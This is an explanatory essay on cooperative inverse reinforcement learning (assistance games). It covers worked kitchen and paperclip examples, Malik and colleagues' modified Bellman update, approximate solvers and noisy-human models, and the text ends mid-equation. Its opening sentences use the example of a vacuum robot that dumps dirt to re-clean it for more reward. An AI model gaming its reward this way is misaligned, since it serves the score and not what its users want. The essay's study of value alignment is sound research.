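# Relaxing the Assumption of Human Rationality in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

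## The assistance game and the rationality it assumes

Value alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue what their users want. Designers usually specify a system's objective in advance as a reward function that scores outcomes, but people are bad at writing such functions. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. One remedy is to have the system infer the objective from what people do.

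An assistance game is a mathematical model of that remedy. A human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to work it out from her actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model under the name in its title, usually shortened to CIRL. "Assistance game" is the newer name.

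The assistance game's older name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program watches an actor and searches for the reward function that the actor's behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in relying on IRL alone. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will start seeking coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of earning reward for the human, whatever her reward turns out to be. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL treats the behaviour it observes as efficient, and efficient behaviour is often a poor lesson. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee will show it where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long, though neither is part of the quickest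 way to make a cup.

An assistance game allows for such teaching, but its original solutions work only if the human is perfectly rational. No human is, and much later research has tried to drop this assumption. "Rational" means several things here, and how far the assumption can be dropped depends on which of them is meant.

### The game

A CIRL game consists of:

- S, a set of world states, which both players see;
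- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant;
- T, a transition distribution, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, holds for the whole game and is visible to the human alone;
- R, a reward function of the state, the two actions and θ, which both players share;
- P₀, a prior distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
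- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The first state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions at the same time, receive the same reward and see what the other did. (Some later versions let one player move before the other.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on everything a player has seen so far, which for the human includes θ. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

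The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning, but both increase the reward that the human and the assistant share, because the assistant helps her more when it has a better estimate of θ. An earlier model of assistance, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, treated the human as a part of the environment for the assistant to predict. In CIRL she is a player, and she can change her behaviour because the assistant is watching.

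### A sandwich or a soup

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a kitchen example. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, so Θ has two members. She cannot tell the assistant directly which dish she wants. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and the soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each round, the human and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish she wants correctly, and 0 otherwise.

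Suppose the human follows a fixed rule that depends only on the dish she wants and what is already on the counter. The assistant then faces a single-agent planning problem. If it could see everything, the problem would be a Markov decision process, in which the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward follows. But the assistant cannot see which dish she wants and has to rely on observing her actions, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this kind an assistance POMDP. The policy that solves it is the assistant's best response to that human, meaning the policy that earns the most reward given her fixed rule.

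The assistant keeps a belief, a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. Suppose the belief starts at even odds between a sandwich and soup, and the assistant prepares meat in the first round. In Malik and colleagues' account, a human who acts as if she were alone chooses her first ingredient at random, from meat and bread if she wants a sandwich and from all three ingredients if she wants soup. Suppose she prepares bread. The probability of that is 1/2 if she wants a sandwich and 1/3 if she wants soup, so Bayes' rule moves the belief to 60% sandwich and 40% soup. If she had prepared tomatoes instead, the assistant would be certain that she wants soup, because she would not start with tomatoes for a sandwich.

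With one round left, the counter holds one meat and one bread. A sandwich needs one more bread, which the human can add herself, so the assistant should do nothing. Soup needs two tomatoes, so each player must add one. A plan's alpha-vector lists the value it achieves in each hidden state. Doing nothing earns 1 if she wants a sandwich and 0 if she wants soup, so its alpha-vector is (1, 0). The alpha-vector for adding a tomato is (0, 1). The value of a plan at a given belief is the sum of these entries, each weighted by the probability of its state. If the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to the sandwich and 0.4 to soup, doing nothing is worth 0.6 and adding a tomato 0.4. The assistant therefore does nothing, and the human doesn't get soup in the 40% of cases where she wants it.

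A plan for more than one round is conditional, consisting of an assistant action now and a further plan for each human action that may follow. For example, the assistant might prepare meat now, then prepare bread next round if the human has made tomatoes or waited, and otherwise do nothing. Exact POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last round. They build longer plans out of shorter ones, compute the alpha-vector of each, and discard plans that others outperform. The Bellman update is the step that computes the value of acting now from the values one round later.

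Now the human is a player again, and the assistant follows the conditional plan just described. She wants soup, which needs two tomatoes and bread, and it is the first round. The Q-value of an action is the total reward she can expect from it, given what the assistant will do afterwards. Adding a tomato has a Q-value of 1, because next round the assistant adds bread, she adds the second tomato, and the soup is ready. Adding bread has a Q-value of 0, because the assistant will then hold back and she cannot add two tomatoes in one round. This difference comes entirely from the assistant's plan, since a cook working alone could start with either ingredient.

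A perfectly rational human picks the action with the highest Q-value. A Boltzmann-rational human picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q-value), so better actions are more likely, and β determines how much more likely. Meat and waiting also have a Q-value of 0 here. If she makes no error on her last move, she prepares tomatoes with probability e^β / (e^β + 3). This probability is 25% at β = 0, where she chooses among the four options at random, about 48% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5.

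### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to show that a rational human in this game does not simply do what she thinks best and let the assistant draw its conclusions.

A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and makes two items, choosing (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), where the first number counts paperclips and the second counts staples. The assistant sees her choice and then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0), and the game ends.

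Left to herself she would earn 2(1 − θ), 1 or 2θ from her own two items. So she makes staples when θ is below one half and paperclips when it is above, and the mixed pair is never better than both alternatives; it only ties with them at exactly 0.5. Take an assistant that expects this. When it sees (0, 2), it concludes that θ lies somewhere below one half, with an average of 1/4. Reward is linear in θ, so the average is all it needs: ninety staples are worth 67.5 in expectation against 50 for the mixed batch, and it makes ninety staples. After (2, 0) it makes ninety paperclips, by the same reasoning. After (1, 1) it concludes that θ is 0.5, where the mixed batch is worth 50 and either of the others 45. Over the whole game, then, she is choosing between these totals:

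| Human makes | Assistant makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92θ |

The mixed pair beats two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ above 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those limits she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, this lowers the value of her own items from 1.02 to 1 but raises the total from 46.92 to 51. The average θ behind a mixed pair is still one half, so the assistant has no reason to change its replies, and the two policies are best responses to each other.

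Under the uniform prior, she departs from her solitary optimum in about 11% of games, which raises the average total from 69 to roughly 69.27. An assistant that could read θ directly would raise it only to about 69.28, so her one small sacrifice recovers nearly all of the value lost because the assistant doesn't know θ. The example is deliberately lopsided, since the assistant can make 45 times as much as she can. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved only that there are games in which the best response to an assistant that expects solitary expertise is something other than solitary expertise.

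"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests the idea in a simulated grid navigation task. A demonstrator steers a robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then acts alone on the reward function it has inferred. A demonstrator who acts like a solitary expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. A demonstrator who approximates the best response visits several good areas. Over 500 sampled reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better and lost less of it after the second kind of demonstration. Both demonstrators were programs, so the result is evidence about incentives but not yet about people. A follow-up varied how optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be, and an intermediate setting worked best. If the robot expects perfection, many reward functions predict the same path, and the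 demonstrator cannot show the robot which one is correct.

### Literal and pedagogic humans

A literal human acts without considering what the assistant will infer, while a pedagogic human chooses her actions partly to inform the assistant. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that has learned it may drive on pavement and must still learn whether it may drive on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human walking to her goal takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, because both routes are equally good. A pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that grass is allowed.

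The assistant can interpret her in either way. An assistant that allows for pedagogy is called pragmatic. Suppose the assistant initially gives a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed, then sees her on the pavement. That probability falls to 1/3 on a literal reading but to zero on a pragmatic one, since a pedagogic human would have used the grass if it were allowed.

Neither kind of human has to make mistakes. The literal human can optimise her own task perfectly, but that does not make her actions informative. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) calculated how little perfect optimisation helps in a block-building task with two candidate shapes. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while the other shape allows a block on the side or on top. If the assistant gives her shape a prior probability b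 and reads her literally, seeing the side move can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), even as the assumed β goes to infinity. If b = 1/4, the maximum is 0.4. Whenever b is below one third, the probability stays below one half, and the assistant finishes the wrong shape whatever she does.

Malik and colleagues found that the optimal pair of policies in the kitchen breaks the deadlock with a convention in which the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it signals a sandwich, because the assistant can count on her to have made tomatoes if she wanted soup. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this kind of signalling helps in a similar cooking game with four recipes. With a simulated human who always chose her best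 action, the pair made the right dish 71% of the time when she was literal and the assistant read her literally, and every time when she was pedagogic and the assistant pragmatic.

### One coordinator in place of two players

Computing such a pair of policies looks circular because her best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. A solution comes from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied teams of controllers who share some information and keep the rest private. They imagined a coordinator who sees only the shared information and gives each controller a prescription, a table that lists an action for each possible piece of private information.

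In their smallest case, two controllers see the same yes-or-no signal, each also sees a private yes-or-no signal, and each makes a yes-or-no choice. A full strategy for one controller fixes a choice for each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator has already seen the common signal, so it only needs to pick a table for each controller that maps the private signal to a choice. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of tables for each value of the common signal, or 32 in all. The shortcut loses nothing, because every pair of strategies in the original problem corresponds to a coordinator's strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

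In an assistance game, both players see the states and each other's actions, and the only private information is θ, which the human knows. The coordinator can therefore give the assistant an action and the human a decision rule that maps each possible θ to an action, such as "tomatoes if soup, nothing if sandwich". The coordinator never sees θ, but it updates its belief about θ when it sees the human's action. Under this rule, if the human chooses tomatoes, soup is the only remaining possibility.

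This is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state combines the world state with θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same reward. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, rather than on the full history. However, the coordinator must choose among all possible decision rules, and their number grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take.

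The coordinator is mathematically convenient but rests on the strong assumption that someone instructs both players and the human follows her instructions exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the optimal pair as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, but acknowledged that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

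### Four assumptions in one word

Fisac and colleagues named two conditions behind the reduction, rationality and prior coordination, and warned that neither is trivial when one of the players is a person. Rationality itself divides further. A "rational human" in the original game meets four conditions:

1. She knows θ.
2. She anticipates the assistant's plan.
3. She picks the best action.
4. She and the assistant have coordinated on one pair of policies beforehand.

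A person can violate any one of these assumptions and satisfy the rest. For example, someone who has not yet found out which dish she likes may reason perfectly and still have no θ to act on. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied such a person, who directs an assistant's choice among several options without knowing at first which gives the highest reward.

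The literal human fails to anticipate the plan. Anticipating it demands a lot of a human, because her Q-values depend on how the assistant will respond to each action she might take, and those responses depend on the assistant's belief, which she cannot see. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can compute this belief or infer it from the assistant's behaviour, and they model her estimation errors as random noise in her choices.

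Most people probably take "rational" to mean picking the best action. If the cook knows that she wants soup and that tomatoes are the signal for it, but reaches for the bread anyway, she violates only this condition.

Two players who make no mistakes can still fail to coordinate. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Blue for blue is the obvious convention, but blue for red works equally well if both players use it. If they use different conventions, the assistant fetches the wrong object every time. Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness in his setting with several options, where a purely communicative code can achieve optimal learning but performs arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes it differently from how the human encodes it.

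This problem is also distinct from the difficulty of the computation. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a repeated version of the game. They first let a single imaginary player choose both policies, which leaves only the computation. Then they made the human and the assistant learn separately and bounded the extra loss, which depends on how often the single player's solution switches policies and how well the assistant keeps up with the switches.

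The 2018 update from Malik and colleagues relaxes only one of the four conditions, that the human picks the best action. It allows any rule that turns her Q-values into probabilities, including Boltzmann rationality. The algorithm still computes those Q-values from the true θ and the assistant's actual conditional plan, so the human in the model knows both. The assistant also plans with the exact rule by which she chooses, so the two still begin play with matching expectations. The paper describes the update as relaxing CIRL's assumption of human rationality, which is accurate for that one condition but not for the other three. The remaining question is which of those three can be relaxed while keeping the game solvable.

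## How the modified Bellman update shrinks the problem

Until 2018, exact methods could solve only very small assistance games, even when the human was perfectly rational, because the coordinator had too many decision rules to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that the reduced problem "still has a much larger action space". The update that Malik and colleagues published removes the decision rules from the search and still gives the assistant an optimal policy.

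### Counting the decision rules

Let A_H be the set of human actions and A_R the set of assistant actions (R stands for "robot", the original papers' term). A decision rule assigns one human action to each of the |Θ| values of θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules. The coordinator can pair any rule with any assistant action, so it has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| actions.

In the kitchen with a sandwich and a soup, each player has four options (three ingredients or nothing), so the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options. If each player has three actions, the coordinator has 27 options when θ has two values, 243 when it has four and 177,147 when it has ten. With the modified update, the planner chooses among three options in each of these three-action cases.

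The difference grows with each round, because a longer plan includes a shorter plan for every possible observation. According to *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011), an exact solver that has kept a set Γ of shorter plans can form up to |A| × |Γ|^|Z| longer ones, where A is the set of actions and Z the set of observations. In an assistance game, the observations are the human's actions. If the human and the assistant each have three actions and θ has two possible values, the coordinator has 27 one-round plans and 27 × 27³ = 531,441 two-round plans before it discards any. A planner that chooses only among the assistant's three actions has 3 one-round plans and 3 × 3³ = 81 two-round plans.

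### Deriving the update

A conditional plan is a pair σ = (a_R, v). The assistant does a_R now, and if the human does a_H, it follows the plan v(a_H) from the next round on. The plan's alpha-vector has an entry α(s, θ; σ) for each world state s and reward parameter θ, which is the total reward from following σ starting in s when the reward parameter is θ.

Suppose first that the human follows a fixed rule and chooses a_H with probability P(a_H | s, θ). The standard Bellman update is then

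α(s, θ; σ) = R(s, θ) + γ · Σ_a_H P(a_H | s, θ) · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α(s′, θ; v(a_H))

This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step, averaged over the human's possible actions and the possible next states.

A rational human has no such fixed rule because her actions depend on v. The probabilities P therefore change with each plan the solver considers, so we cannot specify them in advance as part of the environment.

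Malik and colleagues noticed that the solver doesn't need them beforehand. It works backwards from the last round, so by the time it evaluates σ, it has already computed the alpha-vector of every continuation v(a_H). The human sees s and knows θ, so she can look up the right entry of each alpha-vector. Her Q-value for an action is

Q(s, θ, a_H; σ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α(s′, θ; v(a_H))

The formula leaves out the current reward and the discount, which are the same for all her actions here. It contains no belief because a fully informed player puts all her probability on one hidden state, so the plan's alpha-vector is her own value function. If she were unsure of the state, the solver would have to track her belief and weight the alpha-vector by it. Hadfield-Menell made this the centre of his later account of the update.

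A rational human picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the average over her actions becomes a maximum:

α(s, θ; σ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α(s′, θ; v(a_H))

This is the modified Bellman update. Hadfield-Menell also gives a version for games where the reward depends on the players' actions as well as the state. In that version, the current reward moves inside the maximum, because the human has to weigh an action's immediate reward against what it leads to.

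The speed gain comes from computing the Q-values in the first place, so it is the same for a human who makes errors.

### One backup by hand

A backup is a single application of the update to a plan. The two-round plan from the kitchen example, in which the counter starts empty and the assistant prepares meat first, illustrates how it works. To keep the numbers simple, γ is 1 and the only reward is 1, given at the end for the right dish.

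In the last round, the human adds the item that completes her dish, if a single item is enough. The table gives the value of each continuation for each dish.

| Her first action | On the counter after round one | Assistant's next action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Meat, bread | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Meat, tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 1 |
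| Meat | Two units of meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Meat | Bread | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are her Q-values. If she wants a sandwich, the largest is 1, for bread or for waiting. If she wants soup, the largest is also 1, for tomatoes. The plan's alpha-vector at the empty counter is therefore (1, 1), and the pair makes the right dish whatever the assistant believes at the start.

The coordinator would have examined 16 decision rules for this assistant plan. Two earn (1, 1) by having the human choose tomatoes when the recipe is soup, and either choose bread or wait when it is a sandwich. Six earn (1, 0), two earn (0, 1), and six earn (0, 0). The update computes eight Q-values and takes the largest for each recipe, which gives (1, 1) without listing any rules.

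Other plans also reach (1, 1). For example, the assistant could prepare meat and then bread no matter what the human does. If she wants soup, she supplies both tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she supplies the other bread. The assistant doesn't have to infer anything, but the human has to know that the bread is coming. If she wants soup and starts with bread, as she reasonably might on her own, she ends up with too much bread. Taking the maximum amounts to assuming that she never makes this mistake.

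### Why the shortcut loses nothing

Theorem 1 in the paper states that value iteration with the modified update computes an optimal policy for the assistant in any CIRL game. The proof is that the alpha-vectors give the human's true Q-values, so the maximum picks her best action, and no backup discards an action that an optimal pair of policies needs. The best plan left at the end is therefore optimal.

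Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the value of each of the 16 rules in the kitchen example for a given dish depends only on the action it assigns to that dish. The human can therefore choose the best action for a sandwich without getting a worse result for soup, and vice versa. The resulting rule is best for every θ, so no other rule does better at any belief. Finding it requires computing |A_H| × |Θ| Q-values for each world state, whereas the coordinator had to compare |A_H|^|Θ| rules.

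The human still teaches the assistant, because her Q-values already include the assistant's replies. The search over assistant plans remains because the planner has to find one that responds well to her signals.

Theorem 2 states that the update cuts the time and memory of a single step of value iteration by a factor of order |A_H|^|Θ|. The proof treats the time and memory for one step as proportional to the number of actions, then compares the two action sets. Elsewhere the paper loosely describes POMDP algorithms as exponential in the number of actions. By Pineau and colleagues' count, the number of plans for a given horizon is the number of actions raised to an exponent that itself grows exponentially with the horizon. The reduction over several rounds can therefore be far larger than the factor in Theorem 2. In the earlier example with two values of θ, the coordinator has 9 times as many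 one-round plans as the updated planner, and 6,561 times as many two-round plans.

### Discarding plans safely

There are too many plans for an exact solver to keep, so it discards those it doesn't need. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives the usual criterion: a plan is dominated if at every belief some other plan in the set, not necessarily the same one each time, is worth at least as much. Suppose three plans have the alpha-vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two beats the third in both hidden states, but at any belief one of them is worth at least 0.5, so the third can be discarded. *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* (2012) describes a quick test that compares plans entry by entry, which misses cases like this, and a slower one that solves a linear program and finds every dominated plan.

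In an ordinary POMDP, the solver can safely discard a dominated plan. If a longer plan would have used it after some observation, the solver can substitute another plan that is at least as good at the belief the agent will then hold.

But in an assistance game, the substitution can change that belief. Suppose the solver replaces what the assistant does after the human chooses bread. Her Q-value for bread changes, so she may now choose it for a different dish, and the assistant should infer something different from that choice. A continuation that was better at the old belief could be worse at the new one.

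Malik and colleagues don't explain why this is harmless, but for a rational human it can be shown in two steps. In the first, her decision rule stays fixed while the solver makes the substitution. The belief after bread is therefore unchanged, and the new continuation is at least as good there, so the plan's total value does not fall. In the second, she reconsiders and switches to a different action only if that raises her expected reward, which is also the assistant's, so the value still can't fall. The same reasoning covers a plan with several discarded continuations, since the solver can replace them all before she reconsiders. The second step relies on her maximising expected reward, which a human who makes errors may not do.

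### Approximate solvers

Exact value iteration is too slow for most sizeable problems, even with the modified update, so Malik and colleagues adapted two well-known approximate methods.

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps the best plan for each belief in a finite sample, rather than for every possible belief, so the number of plans never exceeds the number of beliefs in the sample. It simulates the game forward to find beliefs that can arise, adds some of them to the sample, and repeats. In the adapted version, each backup computes the human's Q-values from the next round's alpha-vectors and uses them to predict her action.

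Theorem 3 limits the error of the result. Let d be the largest distance between any reachable belief and the nearest one in the sample, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability. The error is then at most

(R_max − R_min) · d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in a round. Pineau and colleagues had proved the same bound for ordinary POMDPs. Total reward varies by at most (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ), so using a plan chosen for a belief at distance d costs at most d times that in a single backup. Each further backup adds a new error of this size and shrinks the old ones by γ, and the sum of that series brings in the second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

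The shrinking had to be proved for assistance games because the human's predicted behaviour changes from round to round. Malik and colleagues constructed a separate POMDP for each round, with the next round's alpha-vectors included in its hidden state, so that each backup belongs to an ordinary POMDP.

The bound is weak in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.95, it is 400d. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with two recipes would take about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs across the whole range, although a short game may reach only a few of them.

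The argument also has a gap that Malik and colleagues do not discuss. Ordinary PBVI picks the best continuation for each observation separately, which is correct because the chance of an observation doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The adapted formula also picks them separately, but the chance that the human prepares bread depends on what the assistant would do after tomatoes. The resulting continuations may therefore not be the best combination.

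The other method, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), estimates values by simulating the game many times. Silver and Veness introduced it in 2010 in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It needs only a simulator of the problem, not explicit probabilities. It builds a search tree in which each node is a history of actions and observations. Each simulated run starts by drawing a hidden state from the current belief. Inside the tree, the planner picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. When the run leaves the tree, the planner picks random actions until the run ends, then averages the reward into the estimates along the path.

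POMCP handles many states well but many actions badly, because each action at a node needs its own runs. This makes it a poor fit for the coordinator's problem, which has many actions. The adapted version branches only on the assistant's and the human's actions, and stores a separate value for each human action under each θ. When a run samples soup as the hidden dish, it uses the soup values to choose the human's action and then updates only those values. The search learns the simulated human's policy and the assistant's at the same time.

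According to Theorem 4, with suitable exploration this method's value estimates converge to the optimal values, with a bias of order log(N) / N after N visits to a node. In the proof, the method tries every human action infinitely often, so its estimates of the human's Q-values approach the true ones. The problem then reduces to an ordinary POMDP, to which Silver and Veness's guarantee applies.

The proof of Theorem 4 also does not explain how the tree search would avoid settling on an inferior pair of policies. The human's true Q-values depend on the assistant's plan, which is still changing while she learns. Two players who adapt to each other can settle on policies that are best responses to one another but earn less than another pair would, and Hadfield-Menell proved that such inferior pairs exist in some assistance games. Exact value iteration avoids them because it compares whole plans.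 In any case, the theorem's guarantee holds only in the limit, so it gives little assurance about a search that stops after 30,000 runs.

### The 2018 experiments

Malik and colleagues tested all three solvers on larger versions of the kitchen, varying the number of recipes and ingredients. They started with exact value iteration on a two-ingredient kitchen, where each player has three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
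|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.307 |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one, though it reduces the number of actions only 27-fold. The rest of the speedup comes from that reduction compounding over rounds. With four or more recipes, the standard update used up the machine's 16 GB of memory. Adding a third ingredient made the problem harder for both methods, and the standard update failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

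Each version of PBVI ran for an hour. Both reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients, which is the value of a reward of 1 received two rounds later if γ is 0.95. With five ingredients, the standard version found a plan with a value of 0, whereas the adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven. In a test with four recipes, the adapted version scored 0.679 and the standard version 0.451, or about three quarters and one half of 0.9025.

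The POMCP test allowed at most 30,000 simulated runs and included a third method, FV-POMCP, designed for teams whose members can all see what the others do. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted version averaged 0.631 (spread 0.221), FV-POMCP 0.511 (0.124) and standard POMCP 0.429 (0.183). These spreads are wide, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the exact timings. Still, the adapted version's lead is what one would expect, because it has only five assistant actions to try. The coordinator has 3,125 actions in this game, so 30,000 runs allow fewer than ten tries of each at the first move. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted version solved the problem within the limit.

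The last test used a different game, adapted from RockSample, a standard POMDP problem. A Mars rover collects rocks on a five-by-five grid. A scientist knows how valuable each type of rock is but cannot tell the rover. The rover drives itself for part of the day and the scientist steers it for the rest, so it has to learn from her steering which rocks she wants. When the rover could take more than one step at a time on its own, POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately. The adapted algorithm found the optimal policy within two hours when the rover and the scientist took two steps each.

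These results show that planning with the update takes much less computation when the human model is correct. They don't show whether the plans help people, which the paper examines separately through some tests with mismatched simulated humans and a small pilot study. Malik and colleagues expected the same change to work in SARSOP and DESPOT, faster successors to PBVI and POMCP, but did not try it.

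### What still grows

The update removes the human's decision rules from the search, but the assistant still needs a response to each action she might take. The solver can use a set Γ of retained plans to form |A_R| × |Γ|^|A_H| plans that are one round longer. If the human and the assistant have three actions each, that means 3 plans for one round, 81 for two and about 1.6 million for three, before any are discarded. With four actions each, the counts are 4, 1,024 and more than 4 trillion.

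Adding an ingredient slowed solving much more than adding a recipe because a new ingredient gives the human another action, which raises the exponent. A new recipe only makes each alpha-vector longer, and going from two recipes to six raised the solving time from 0.07 to 0.31 seconds.

Hadfield-Menell concluded that a CIRL game now takes roughly as long to solve as a POMDP of similar size. That is fair for the exact method, but POMDPs are themselves slow to solve. Pineau and colleagues wrote that exact methods are doubly exponential in the number of rounds in the worst case, though with good pruning the number of plans often seems to grow only exponentially.

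Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count the policies in a simpler game, in which the human acts once and the assistant then replies. The human has |A_H|^|Θ| possible policies, and the assistant has |A_R|^|A_H|, one for each way of assigning replies to her actions. With ten values of θ and ten actions for each player, each player has ten billion policies. For any one assistant policy, the maximum in the modified update gives the human's best policy immediately, but there are still ten billion assistant policies, and finding the best one is intractable in general.

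## Replacing the perfectly rational human with a noisy one

The maximum in the modified update is the only place where the human's perfect rationality enters the calculation. By that point the solver has a Q-value for each of her actions, so it can apply some other rule for choosing among them. Malik and colleagues made this change in the same 2018 paper. Let π_H be a rule that turns her Q-values into a probability for each action. The generalised update is

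α(s, θ; σ) = R(s, θ) + γ · Σ_a_H π_H(a_H | Q(s, θ, ·; σ)) · Q(s, θ, a_H; σ)

where Q(s, θ, ·; σ) stands for the Q-values of all her actions together. The solver computes them as before, then averages them using her choice probabilities instead of taking the largest.

In the earlier two-round kitchen plan, the assistant prepares meat, then does nothing if the human has made bread, and adds bread if she has made tomatoes or waited. With a rational human, the plan's alpha-vector is (1, 1). If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 in the first round, and still makes no errors in the last, the alpha-vector falls to (0.73, 0.48). When she wants a sandwich, two of her four first actions lead to one, and she picks one of them with probability 2e / (2e + 2), or 73%. When she wants soup, only making tomatoes leads to it, and she does that 48% of the time.

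Suppose the assistant instead adds tomatoes after she makes bread. Bread now leads to soup instead of a sandwich, so the alpha-vector becomes (0.48, 0.73). Both plans are worth (1, 1) if the human is rational, so the solver could choose either. If she is noisy, the assistant should choose the plan that tolerates more mistakes when she wants the dish it thinks is more likely. When the chance that she wants a sandwich is 60%, the original plan is worth 0.63 and the altered one 0.58.

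### Which humans the update allows

The rule π_H does not have to be sensible. These all qualify:

- Boltzmann choice, where better actions are more likely;
- ε-greedy choice, where she takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all her actions;
- threshold choice, where she picks at random among the actions worth at least some fixed amount;
- always choosing the worst action.

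The update requires the solver to know π_H, including any parameters such as β or ε. It also requires the true Q-values, computed from the real θ, the real effects of the human's actions and the plan the assistant will actually follow. These Q-values account for the human's own future mistakes, because the alpha-vectors of later rounds already average over them. So although the modeled human may err at any turn, she knows exactly how often she will err later. No choice of π_H can express the errors of someone who misjudges the assistant's plan or her own reliability.

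Noise also makes the scale of the rewards matter. For a Boltzmann human, leaving the current reward out of the Q-values is still harmless, but leaving out the discount is equivalent to dividing β by γ. For a threshold human, both omissions matter. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the kitchen example, where success earns 1, a human with β = 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely to pick an action that guarantees the right dish as one that ruins it.

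### A pedagogic human who makes mistakes

Fisac and colleagues had put a Boltzmann-rational human into the game a year earlier, by a different route. Their method works with the assistant's belief b directly. The human sees the assistant's action before choosing her own, and Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) is the total reward the pair can expect if the two take those actions when the true parameter is θ. Four equations define the solution:

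1. π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))
2. b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ)
3. π_R(s, b) = the a_R that maximises Σ_θ Σ_a_H b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)
4. Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, π_R(s′, b′); θ)]

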